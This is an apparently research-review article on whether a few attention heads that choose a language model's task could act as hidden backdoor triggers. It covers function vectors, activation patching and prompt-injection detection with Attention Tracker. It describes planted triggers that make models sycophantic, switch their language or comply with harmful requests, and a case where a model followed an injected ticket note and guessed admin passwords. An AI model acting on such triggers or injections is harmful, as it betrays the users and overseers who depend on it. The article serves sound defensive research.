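# Could a small set of components hijack a language model's task selection as a hidden trigger?

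## What are task selection, hidden triggers and model components?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The same network can translate, summarise, answer trivia or write code, and it has no external setting for choosing between these tasks. Task selection is the internal process that determines, based on the input text, which task the model performs.

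Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside trained networks, have traced part of task selection to a small number of components. Security researchers have long studied backdoors, which are behaviours that someone implants in a model and that appear only when a particular trigger is present. If a few components determine which task a model performs, then an input that affects them, or a trigger that training has tied to them, might switch the model to a task or goal that its user never asked for. Judging how realistic this is requires some terminology and an understanding of what the usual experiments can and cannot prove.

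### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position in the text. Each layer adds something to this vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied Gaperon-8B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries.

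Two sorts of component do the adding. An attention head reads information from other positions in the text: it scores the earlier positions for relevance to the current one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of what it found there. The MLP, the feed-forward part of the layer, transforms the state at one position without reading any other. If h_l is the state at some position after layer l, then

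h_l = h_(l−1) + attention_l + MLP_l

The attention term is itself a sum of one vector per head. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) relies on this to isolate one head's contribution and average it over many prompts, or swap it for another without changing the rest of the sum. The smallest model in the paper, GPT-J, has 448 heads (28 layers of 16), and the largest, Llama 2 70B, has 5,120, so "a few heads" is a small fraction of the total in either model.

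The equation doesn't show the order in which the components run. In the Llama and Qwen models that *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined, the MLP reads the state after that layer's heads have written to it, and each later layer reads everything that earlier ones wrote. A vector that an early head adds can therefore change what dozens of later components do. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the state into a logit, a raw score, for each token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. Heads can't read from later positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt, and most of the experiments focus on that position.

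### One prompt format, two tasks

Todd and colleagues used a prompt that lists several word pairs, with Q before each word and A before its answer, and ends with a new word that has no answer. If the pairs are hot → cold and rich → poor, and the new word is "day", the right answer is "night". If the pairs change to hot → chaud and rich → riche, the right answer becomes "jour". No instruction mentions antonyms or French, so only the examples determine which answer is right.

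GPT-J depends heavily on the examples in tasks of this kind. Todd and colleagues took words from six such tasks that the model handled correctly after ten examples. Accuracy fell to 5.5% when they presented the same words with no examples, and to 39.1% when they kept the examples but shuffled the answers among them, so that the pairs no longer followed any rule. Shuffled answers still reveal part of the task, since a list of mismatched French words shows that a French word is wanted.

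In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the prompt. Written instructions can also select a task, but in-context learning suits experiments well because a researcher can change the task and hold nearly everything else fixed. Such experiments led to the function vector, a sum of average head outputs that makes a model perform a demonstrated task when added to the residual stream.

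### Backdoors, triggers and attack success

A backdoor is implanted in a model to make it produce the attacker's chosen behaviour when a trigger is present and behave as usual otherwise. The trigger is a word, phrase or other feature of the input, and the behaviour it activates is called the payload.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example of a hidden trigger. A model learns to answer questions about capitals correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Asked for the capital of Peru by someone who thinks it is Quito, it answers Lima. A backdoored version does the same unless the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the question, in which case it agrees with the user and answers Quito. Someone testing the model without knowing the phrase would see nothing odd.

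Triggers can take forms other than fixed strings. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work in which the trigger was a set of fragments scattered over a conversation, and another case in which it was fine-tuning the model (training it further on new data).

Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested inputs on which the model shows the payload. They normally report ASR for triggered inputs, alongside the model's accuracy on clean inputs. In Khilar's models, a working backdoor has an ASR near 100% and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 88%.

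An attack success rate (ASR) is only as reliable as its rule for counting hits. The post *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* describes a version of Llama 2 whose trigger produced one fixed refusal. With 32 attention heads disabled, the ASR was roughly 65% when only the exact refusal sentence counted, but about 99% when refusals in any wording counted. Disabling the heads had slightly changed the wording of some refusals but left the backdoor nearly intact.

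### How much a trigger can change

Payloads differ in how much of the model's behaviour they take over, and a result about one level may not hold at the next.

The shallowest is a fixed reply, like the refusal just described. Once the trigger appears, the model produces the same text whatever the user asked, so it hardly needs to select a task.

Switching the model to a different task is a larger change, because the output still depends on the input but through a different operation. Gaperon-8B's developers planted a harmless backdoor of this kind during its original training. A three-word Latin phrase switches the model's output from English to French, and the French still has to fit the prompt. Khilar's payload also changes the task, since the model has to find the user's suggestion before repeating it. Some cases are hard to categorize. For example, one of the backdoors that Yu and colleagues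 built makes a news classifier label world news as sport, which changes one answer, but the model is still classifying news.

At the deepest level, a trigger changes the model's goal. Researchers infer a goal from behaviour across many situations, when one aim explains that behaviour better than a list of separate habits would. If a triggered model recommends a certain company's laptop, that reply alone could be a memorised sentence or the result of a task such as writing an advertisement. If the same trigger also slants the model's summaries of product reviews towards the company, and leads it to choose the company's software when it writes code, a goal becomes the simpler explanation. Yu and colleagues also built a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Its effect is broad, but removing a restriction is, on its own, poor evidence that the model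 is pursuing a goal.

### What the attacker can reach

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks on AI systems partly by what the attacker controls. Three kinds of access matter here.

An attacker with access only to the input can type into the model directly, or can control a web page or document that an application later feeds to it. These attacks do not change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. NIST notes that they work largely because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. For example, a document that somebody wants summarised can contain text that reads like a new task.

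An attacker with access to the training data can insert or alter some of the examples from which the model learns. This does not require breaking into any system, because developers collect much of that data from the public internet. But a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears in an input, so the attacker must either supply the trigger or choose one that ordinary users will supply unknowingly.

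An attacker with access to the model's weights is in the strongest position. They can train the model however they like or edit the weights directly, then publish the result for others to download. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) tests backdoors created by both poisoned training and direct weight editing, because the two methods might leave different traces inside the model.

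Interpretability experiments need access that input-only attackers lack. A researcher can change what an attention head adds to the residual stream by overwriting its output while the model runs. Someone who can only type a prompt can influence the head only by finding text that changes its output. So an experiment showing that ten heads control the task does not show that a prompt could control those heads.

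### Activation patching

Researchers mainly use activation patching to find out which components matter. They copy a component's activation (its output during a particular run) from one run into another and measure how this changes what the model produces.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate activation patching with facts about landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but replaces one component's activation with the saved one. If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about which landmark is in question. The researcher then repeats the test for every other component of interest.

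Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, the experiment can find only components that respond to the landmark. It misses components that respond to features the prompts share, such as being in English or having a place as the answer, because these components behave identically in both runs. Similarly, patching between the antonym prompt and the French prompt will find components that distinguish the two tasks, but miss any that respond only to the need for a one-word answer.

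Studies of triggers usually compare three runs. In the clean run the behaviour of interest occurs. In the corrupt run the researcher has spoiled the input so that the behaviour disappears. The patched run is the corrupt run with one clean activation restored. The naming can mislead, because when the behaviour of interest is a backdoor, the "clean" run is the one that contains the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues use the words this way, and score each component by its recovery:

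recovery = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

Each term is a measurement of the output. One such measurement is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English tokens, so a positive number means the model favours French.

Suppose the clean run, with the trigger, scores +6, the corrupt run scores −4, and restoring one head's activation brings the score to −1. Recovery is then (−1 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 30%. It would be 100% if the score returned to +6 and 0% if it stayed at −4. Kulumba and colleagues found negative recovery at many middle layers and attributed it to the restored activation clashing with its corrupt surroundings, which is a reason not to read negative values as evidence that a component opposes the behaviour.

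*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared several measurements and several ways of corrupting prompts, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found that these choices can change which components appear important. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer to measure logit differences rather than probabilities, because adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting probability.

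### Ablation, necessity and sufficiency

Ablation means removing or neutralising a component's output to test whether a behaviour needs that component. The crudest version replaces the output with zeros. But zero has no special meaning inside a network, and if a head never outputs zeros in normal use, zeroing it may give later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive. The behaviour may then break for that reason, even if it doesn't need the head. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts is less disruptive. Inserting the activation from a corrupt run is usually less disruptive still, and makes ablation the reverse of the patching just described.

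Restoring a clean activation in a corrupt run tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while replacing a clean activation with a corrupt one in a clean run tests whether the component is necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the results of these tests can differ, using an example in which two components, A and B, feed a third.

| How the components combine | Restore A in the corrupt run | Spoil A in the clean run | Verdict on A |
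|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | The behaviour returns | Nothing changes, because B still works | Sufficient, not necessary |
| Both A and B must work | Nothing changes, because B is still corrupt | The behaviour breaks | Necessary, not sufficient |

Real models do what the first row describes. Some have backup heads, which contribute little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. Ablating the original head would then show only 30% of what it had been contributing, and a hurried reader would call it unimportant. Backup heads are a bigger problem for a defender, because disabling the heads that carry a trigger may cause other heads to take over.

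"Sufficient" here means sufficient with the rest of the model in place and running. The output of a late component depends on the components before it, so restoring that output can bring back the whole behaviour even though a dozen earlier components were needed to produce the output.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's internal activations. Kulumba and colleagues trained one at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. A probe takes little compute and doesn't change the model, but it detects only a correlation. The model may not use the information the probe finds.

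Probes can also miss information that the model uses. On prompts containing the Latin trigger, the French-English probes classified the state as English through most of the middle and later layers, right up to the point where the model produced French. Yet corrupting the state at the last position in any of those layers stopped the switch, so the signal was present in a form that probes trained on ordinary French had not learned to recognise. Yu and colleagues trained non-linear probes on examples with and without the trigger, and these separated the two with 90 to 100% accuracy from the first layer on. This training requires triggered examples, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor does not have.

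### Two meanings of "task vector" and "backdoor vector"

The names "task vector" and "backdoor vector" are each used for two quite different objects. One is a difference between two sets of weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro et al., 2022) defines a task vector as a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński et al., 2025) extends the idea by subtracting the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from those of a backdoored one. Such a vector has an entry for every weight it covers, potentially billions, and adding it to a model's weights produces a new model.

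In the other sense, the vector consists of activations. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes task vectors that researchers extract from the residual stream while a model reads a set of examples, and presents them alongside function vectors as a rival account of how the model stores a prompt's task. Yu and colleagues similarly use "backdoor vector" for a sum of average head outputs on triggered inputs that can switch a backdoor on or off. Such a vector has only as many entries as the residual stream (4,096 in Gaperon-8B, for example), and adding it affects a single run without changing the weights. From here on, "task vector" and "backdoor vector" refer to activations.

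## Do a few components select the task in an ordinary model?

When a prompt demonstrates a simple task with examples, a small set of attention heads can often determine which task the model performs. The main evidence comes from the function vectors that Todd and colleagues extracted in 2023. Later experiments showed that the result holds less widely than the original paper suggested.

Todd and colleagues first ran a crude test. They ran GPT-J on many antonym prompts, averaged the whole residual stream at the last position after layer 12, and added this average to a new prompt that contained a word but no examples. GPT-J then produced the word's opposite 24.3% of the time. The average therefore held some information about the task, along with much else. To isolate that information, they looked for the attention heads that produced it.

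### Building a function vector

The method considers only attention heads, because heads are the components that move information from the examples to the last position. It starts with a set of prompts, P_t, that demonstrate task t and that the model answers correctly. For each head j, the researchers average the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at the last position:

ā_j(t) = (1/|P_t|) Σ a_j(p), summed over the prompts p in P_t

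They then shuffle the answers among the examples and run the model on the shuffled prompt, p̃, but overwrite head j's output with its average from the proper prompts. The head's causal indirect effect (CIE) is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer, y:

CIE_j(p̃) = P(y | p̃, with a_j replaced by ā_j(t)) − P(y | p̃)

Suppose a shuffled antonym prompt gives "night" a probability of 5%, and overwriting one head raises this to 12%. The head's effect on that prompt is 0.07. Averaging over the shuffled prompts for each task, and then over all the tasks, gives the head's average indirect effect (AIE). The heads with the highest AIE are the function-vector heads, and they form a set A. The function vector for task t is the sum of their average outputs:

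v_t = Σ ā_j(t), summed over the heads j in A

To test the vector, the researchers add it to the residual stream at one layer, at the last position of a new prompt, so h_l becomes h_l + v_t.

The ranking averages over tasks, so A contains the same heads for antonyms, translation and capital cities, and only the vectors these heads write differ. This makes the heads a more attractive target than separate sets for each task, because anyone controlling their output could in principle choose among many tasks. Yu and colleagues later obtained their backdoor vectors by applying the same method to triggered prompts.

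In GPT-J, the function-vector heads are mostly in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the examples. The antonym prompt differs from the French one in these answers.

### Success rates

Todd and colleagues used about 2% of each model's heads and added the vector about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy before and after adding it, on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English to French, past tense and plurals.

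| Model | Heads in the sum | Examples with shuffled answers | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 10 of 448 | 39.1% → 90.8% | 5.5% → 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 50 of 2,816 | 32.5% → 90.7% | 6.7% → 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 of 5,120 | 52.3% → 96.5% | 8.2% → 83.8% |

These figures count only words that the model handles correctly after ten proper examples, so they measure how much of that performance the vector restores. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J reached 46.1% accuracy and Llama 2 70B reached 74.2% with the vector and no examples.

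The vector does better with shuffled examples than with none, because shuffled examples already reveal part of the task. Without examples, it restores a little over half of GPT-J's performance on average, but results vary widely between tasks. In a task-by-task breakdown, the vector for capital cities reached 83.2% and the one for past tense only 19.7%.

Still, choosing heads helps a great deal. Adding GPT-J's average whole state instead of the ten-head sum gave just 9.5% without examples, against 57.5%.

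The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J the opening "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", with various words in place of x, and added the antonym vector at the last position and at each generated token. The share of continuations containing an antonym rose from 2.4% to 52.7%. The vector, which is the summed output of ten heads, often outweighed the text's explicit cue for a synonym.

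A function vector seems to do more than raise the scores of likely answers. Todd and colleagues passed the vectors through the model's final matrix to see which tokens they gave the highest scores to. For the plural vector these were plural nouns, but for the English-to-French vector they were meaningless fragments. They then built substitute vectors that reproduced only the scores of the top 100 tokens. The substitute for the antonym vector reached 4.8% accuracy, while the real one reached 48.2%. Function vectors also lose most of their effect when added in late layers. Later components apparently have to act on the vector to produce the answer, so the function-vector heads can set the task without performing it.

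More recent models behave similarly. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It used a simpler vector, calculated by subtracting the average state without examples from the average state with them. The vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, whereas the correct answer became readable from the state only around layers 28 to 32. They also tended to work better on tasks the model already did well without examples, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87. This suggests that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has and can't add new ones, which is only mildly reassuring if the model can already write code and send emails.

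### Overriding the examples in a prompt

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently found much the same phenomenon at about the same time. They ran a model on a set of examples followed by a dummy question, and saved the whole state at the last position after an intermediate layer, rather than singling out heads. They then ran the model on a real question without examples, and replaced the state at the same layer with the saved one.

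Across 18 tasks and models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the models' accuracy with examples. With neither the examples nor the saved state, accuracy was 10 to 20%.

Their most relevant experiment for hijacking left the examples in place. The prompt demonstrated one task while the researchers injected the task vector of another:

| Task in the examples | Injected task | Accuracy on the first task, no injection | Accuracy on the injected task |
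|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Capitalise the letter | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Present to past tense | Present to "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

Every example in the prompt demonstrated the first task, but the model mostly performed the second, so the injection switched the task rather than only disrupting the first. However, the injected state contains everything that all the heads and MLPs had written at that position up to the chosen layer. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of task passes through one place in the model, but it doesn't show that a few heads put it there.

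*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that injection works because a task vector combines the examples in the prompt and then acts like a single representative example. If so, injection should work poorly for tasks that no single example could convey, which would include most of what people call goals.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Induction heads were proposed as an alternative to function-vector heads in explaining in-context learning. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Marie Curie" appears in a text and "Marie" appears again later, an induction head makes "Curie" more likely to come next. Such a head can continue patterns without representing any task.

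In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score each head for induction, they fed the model a random string of 50 tokens twice and measured how much of the head's attention went to the token after the current token's previous occurrence. They used the CIE procedure to score each head as a function-vector head. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five.

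They then ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads, replacing each head's output with its average, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Most of these tasks had not been used to select the heads. Ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than ablating induction heads did, and the difference grew with model size.

Ablating induction heads did some harm at first. But heads that score highly on one measure tend to score fairly highly on the other, so some of the ablated induction heads were also acting as function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, ablating induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters did about as much harm as ablating random heads. Sparing the top induction heads didn't reduce the harm from ablating function-vector heads in the same way.

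Earlier researchers had credited induction heads with in-context learning, partly because they measured something different, namely how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads matter more than function-vector heads for that measure in all but the smallest models. Induction heads appeared about 1,000 steps into a training run of 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction.

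These ablations add to the work of Todd and colleagues by testing whether the heads are necessary as well as sufficient. But they can't show that a model has been redirected to another task, because it may fail at antonyms without switching to one.

### Task selection in small transformers

Nobody fully knows how the heads in a large model select a task. Researchers can work this out in small transformers trained on artificial sequences, and two studies used Markov chains to do so. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend on an earlier symbol, usually the one just before.

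In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) varied the lag, which is the distance between each symbol and the earlier symbol it depended on. The lag was one place in some sequences and two or three in others. The transition probabilities stayed fixed, so the model only had to infer the lag from the sequence and look back that far.

Transformers with three attention layers and no MLPs learned to do this, while two such layers were not enough. D'Angelo and colleagues also set the weights of a three-layer model by hand, matched the trained models' performance and obtained similar attention patterns. In their construction, the first layer works out how well each possible lag explains each symbol, and the second averages these scores over the sequence. The third layer contains the selective induction head, which gives lag k the weight

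w_k = exp(β s_k) / Σ exp(β s_m), summed over all lags m

where s_k is the average score for lag k and β sets how decisive the choice is. With two lags scoring 0.3 and 0.7, and β = 10, the better one receives about 98% of the weight.

A modest difference in evidence thus leads the model to select one task almost exclusively, which an attacker would want to exploit. But s_k is an average over the whole sequence, so in this construction a short insertion into a long, clear sequence would hardly change it.

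In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers with MLPs on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, each with ten states and its own transition probabilities. A network could solve this problem either by memorising the chains and recognising which one had produced a sequence, or by estimating the transition probabilities from the sequence itself, which would also work on new chains.

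In the memorising networks, the early components turn each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector, λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors into a task vector:

φ_n = (1/n) Σ λ(s_(i−1), s_i), summed over positions i = 1 to n

The final MLP then combines φ_n with the current symbol to predict the next one. Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence generated by chain B and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from chain A. The network's predictions then followed chain B's transition probabilities.

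This is the cleanest available case of changing a task by changing one vector. It works because the final MLP gets its information about the chain from φ_n, so a false φ_n gives it the wrong chain. However, the swap replaces the entire output of one of only two attention layers, so it offers little evidence about how few heads would be enough to change the task in a large model.

The swap experiments also tested only networks that had memorised their chains. With more than about 94 chains, the networks first learned to estimate the probabilities afresh, using an induction head. Gibson and colleagues estimate that with up to roughly 7,000 chains, these networks would still switch to memorising if trained for long enough. Nobody has shown that language models work in a similar way, but if they do, a swap should be easier when the model is recognising a familiar task than when it is working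 out a new one.

### Contributions from individual examples

Todd and colleagues compute their function vectors by averaging over many prompts. Each individual input produces its own version of the vector, and an attacker who controls only part of the input would want to know how much each part contributes to it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured this mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They added up the outputs of the function-vector heads on a single prompt to get that prompt's vector, v. They then blocked attention so that the last position could read only the question and example i, which gave a separate vector v_i for each example. The full vector was close to a weighted sum of these:

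v ≈ Σ w_i v_i, summed over the examples

The average cosine similarity between the two sides was at least 0.925, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The rebuilt vector set the task on a prompt without examples nearly as well as the original. The weights w_i were the same for every prompt in a batch and depended only on an example's place in the list.

When the examples are all equally clear, later ones tend to receive more attention, but this changes when some are ambiguous. For instance, "Paris → Paris" could illustrate either copying a word or capitalising it, whereas "paris → Paris" fits only capitalising. Wang and colleagues built prompts with two ambiguous examples for every clear one and found that the function-vector heads attended more to the clear examples. The difference grew when the model could compare the examples with one another, and it disappeared when the researchers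 replaced the ambiguous examples' keys (the vectors that determine how much attention a position receives) with keys from clear ones.

So these heads don't simply count examples, and a minority of clear ones can have a disproportionate influence on the task. Because the examples are part of the input, an attacker who can only write text could plausibly use them to influence the function-vector heads, although Wang and colleagues did not test attacks.

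### Heads that work against the correct answer

Todd and colleagues ranked heads by how much they help the model produce the correct answer. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) looked for both helpful and harmful effects, and found that some heads sensitive to the demonstrated task make the correct answer less likely.

The experiments used three Pythia models of 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt labelled four pairs of digits A or B according to a hidden rule, such as "A if the sum is more than 7", and the model had to label a fifth pair. Wang measured the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one, and used activation patching to find heads that raised this difference (supporting) or lowered it (suppressing). Across six combinations of model and rule family, Wang classified heads as supporting 54 times and as suppressing 27 times.

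Setting the suppressing heads' outputs to zero improved accuracy in all six cases, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the smallest model, on one family of rules, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-probability difference by 0.25, and removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups barely changed it, so an experimenter who tested them only together could easily have concluded that these heads didn't matter.

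The roles also depend on the task. One group of heads suppressed the correct label on a rule task but supported the correct answer on antonyms. An average over tasks, like the AIE, could give such a head a score near zero even though it has a strong effect on each task.

However, the models were small and not good at these tasks. The smallest scored 54.6% on one rule family before the intervention and 61.4% after it, while guessing between the two labels would score about 50%. Wang also selected heads by how directly their outputs favoured one label over the other, so the AIE ranking may pick different heads. The finding is a good reason to distrust any account in which a few heads all push the same way, but it doesn't show how strongly heads counteract each other in a large model.

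### How few heads, and in how many models?

The most serious challenge to the original result is a broader replication, *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025). It tested function vectors and the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues on up to 36 models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and 11 simple tasks. It compared each model's accuracy with the vector added and no examples in the prompt to its accuracy after five examples. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given fraction of that five-example accuracy.

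| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, tuned settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even the tuned figures are optimistic, because for each combination Da Silva and colleagues kept the best result over many layers, strengths and numbers of heads. The default settings use at most 16 heads in models of up to 14 billion parameters and 64 in larger ones. With these settings, a function vector came close to replacing the examples in only one case out of five.

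Some of these failures may be due more to the method than to the model. Adding a fixed vector at one layer only roughly imitates heads that write at several layers, so a model might rely on a few heads without responding well to the vector. But some cases needed many more heads. For capital cities in Mistral 7B, the vector had little effect until it included 128 heads, roughly a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Translation from English also generally needed more heads than translation into English.

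Redundancy also makes the components harder to count. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) attached an adjustable gate to every head in four Llama 3 models. Each gate multiplied its head's output by a number between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). The researchers adjusted the gates so that the model predicted correct answers well, while also pushing the gates towards either 0 or 1. They counted a head as supporting the task if its gate stayed open despite being pushed towards 0.

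Ten runs with different random starting points often arrived at different sets of heads. On a collection of syntax tasks, only about 1% of heads supported the task in all ten runs, but around 70% did so in at least one. Some of this variation may come from the fitting procedure, but Nam and colleagues interpret it as evidence that a model contains several largely separate sets of heads, each enough for the task on its own. If so, a head's role depends on which others are active, much as with backup heads.

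That makes "the heads that select the task" a less definite group than the function-vector method implies. But redundancy would not necessarily protect a model against hijacking, because an attacker needs only one set of heads that is sufficient to impose the new task, even if other sets could do the same.

Other components carry task information too. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identifies "lexical task heads" in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that barely overlap with the model's top 20 function-vector heads. Nam and colleagues also found that they could disable learning from examples while often leaving the model able to follow written instructions, so controlling the function-vector heads may not be enough to control a task that the user requests in words.

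### Open-ended goals

None of these experiments changed a model's goal. Todd and colleagues describe their tasks as relatively simple, and Hendel and colleagues used only tasks with one-token answers. Both groups counted an experiment as a success if the model produced the right word, which is not evidence that it had a goal.

The closest evidence of a broader effect is anecdotal. Todd and colleagues report that after their English-to-French vector made GPT-J translate a word, the model sometimes continued the whole sentence in French. The vector evidently affected more than the single answer, but changing the model's language is a much smaller effect than changing its aim.

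The result may also not extend easily to more complex tasks. In the gating experiments, 18 to 38% of heads, depending on the model, supported mathematical reasoning in every run, compared with about 1% for syntax. Multi-step maths seems to need much more of the network than syntax does, and pursuing a goal over a long piece of work would presumably need at least as much as maths. A few heads might still set the goal while many others carry it out, as happens with antonyms, but nobody has tested this.

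Research on steering vectors, a general term for vectors added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, supports the same conclusion. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies and notes that most successes came from multiple-choice tests and simplified tasks. Even when a vector worked on average, it often had no effect on particular inputs or pushed the model in the wrong direction, and strong steering could make the text worse. A hijacked goal would have to work despite these problems to be of much use to an attacker.

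## Can an input redirect task selection when nothing has been implanted?

An input can make an unmodified model switch tasks. In a prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction in text that the model should only process, such as an email or a web page, and the model carries out that instruction instead of the user's. It is less clear how much the switch depends on a few attention heads.

### Prompt injection as a change of task

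*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko et al., 2024) defines prompt injection as a change of task. An application gives the model an instruction for a target task, along with some data. The attacker adds an instruction for another task, the injected task, to the data. The attack succeeds if the model performs the injected task instead of the target task. In the paper's example, the target task is judging the attitude expressed in a sentence, and the injected task is printing "hacked".

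Models released in 2026 still follow instructions injected into their input. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, started with 2,000 attacks on each of two open-weight models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B followed the injected instruction in 747 cases and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it in 335. One prompt asked Qwen to summarise a support ticket about travel expenses, but a note in the ticket told it to list the administrator login pages instead. Qwen guessed some likely addresses and default passwords.

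The model is following an instruction, as it was trained to do, but the instruction comes from someone with no authority to give it. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model's components, and can ask for anything the model can already do.

Some injections also resemble backdoors. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes conditional injections, which instruct the model to do something only if a stated condition holds, so a test that doesn't meet the condition won't reveal the behaviour. The condition works like a trigger, but it is in the text rather than the weights, so it disappears with the text unless an agent has saved the instruction for later tasks.

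### How Attention Tracker works

Hung and colleagues found that during an injection, certain heads at the last position shift attention from the original instruction to the injected one. They built a detector, Attention Tracker, based on this shift.

For each head, the method adds up the attention that the last position pays to the tokens of the original instruction, I:

A(I) = Σ α_i, summed over the tokens i in I

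Here α_i is the head's attention weight on token i, so A(I) is the instruction's share of the head's attention.

To find the heads that shift most reliably, Hung and colleagues took 30 random sentences written by GPT-4 and made a second version of each with a simple injected instruction at the end. They ran the model on both versions and calculated the mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ, of each head's A(I). They kept a head if

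(μ_normal − kσ_normal) − (μ_attack + kσ_attack) > 0

with k = 4. Suppose a head gives the instruction 60% of its attention on normal prompts and 20% on attacked ones. If both standard deviations are 4 percentage points, the left side is (0.60 − 0.16) − (0.20 + 0.16) = 0.08, and the head qualifies. If both are 6 points, the result is −0.08 and it doesn't, although the average drop is the same.

The heads that pass are the "important heads". In Llama 3 8B, they are about 0.3% of all heads, or roughly three of 1,024. Attention Tracker averages A(I) over these heads to get a focus score, and flags the input as an attack if the score falls below a threshold. The model already computes attention weights when it processes the input, so the detector doesn't need an extra run of the model.

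Hung and colleagues measured Attention Tracker's accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Attention Tracker scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on two collections of mostly short prompts, tested with five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

The number of heads averaged made a large difference. On one of the collections, averaging over every head in Llama 3 8B gave an AUROC of 0.821, the top 0.3% gave 0.986, and the top 0.1%, about one head, gave 0.869. Most of the important heads were in the first few or the middle layers, but Hung and colleagues do not report whether any were also function-vector heads.

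### Retests on agents and newer models

Language models increasingly work as agents that retrieve data and take actions over many steps. In October 2026, Kawasaki and Lee tested Attention Tracker in this setting in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, using the same five models as the original study. One of their benchmarks, AgentDojo, puts injected instructions in the records and messages that an agent fetches with its tools.

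They also built an alternative, AttnDA, which uses every head and gives more weight to those that better separate attacks from harmless inputs. The table shows the average AUROC over the five models.

| Test data | Attention Tracker, heads chosen on synthetic sentences | Attention Tracker, heads chosen on similar data | AttnDA, trained on similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts (deepset) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
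| Email assistant (LLMail-Inject) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Tool use (InjecAgent) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Multi-step agent (AgentDojo) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

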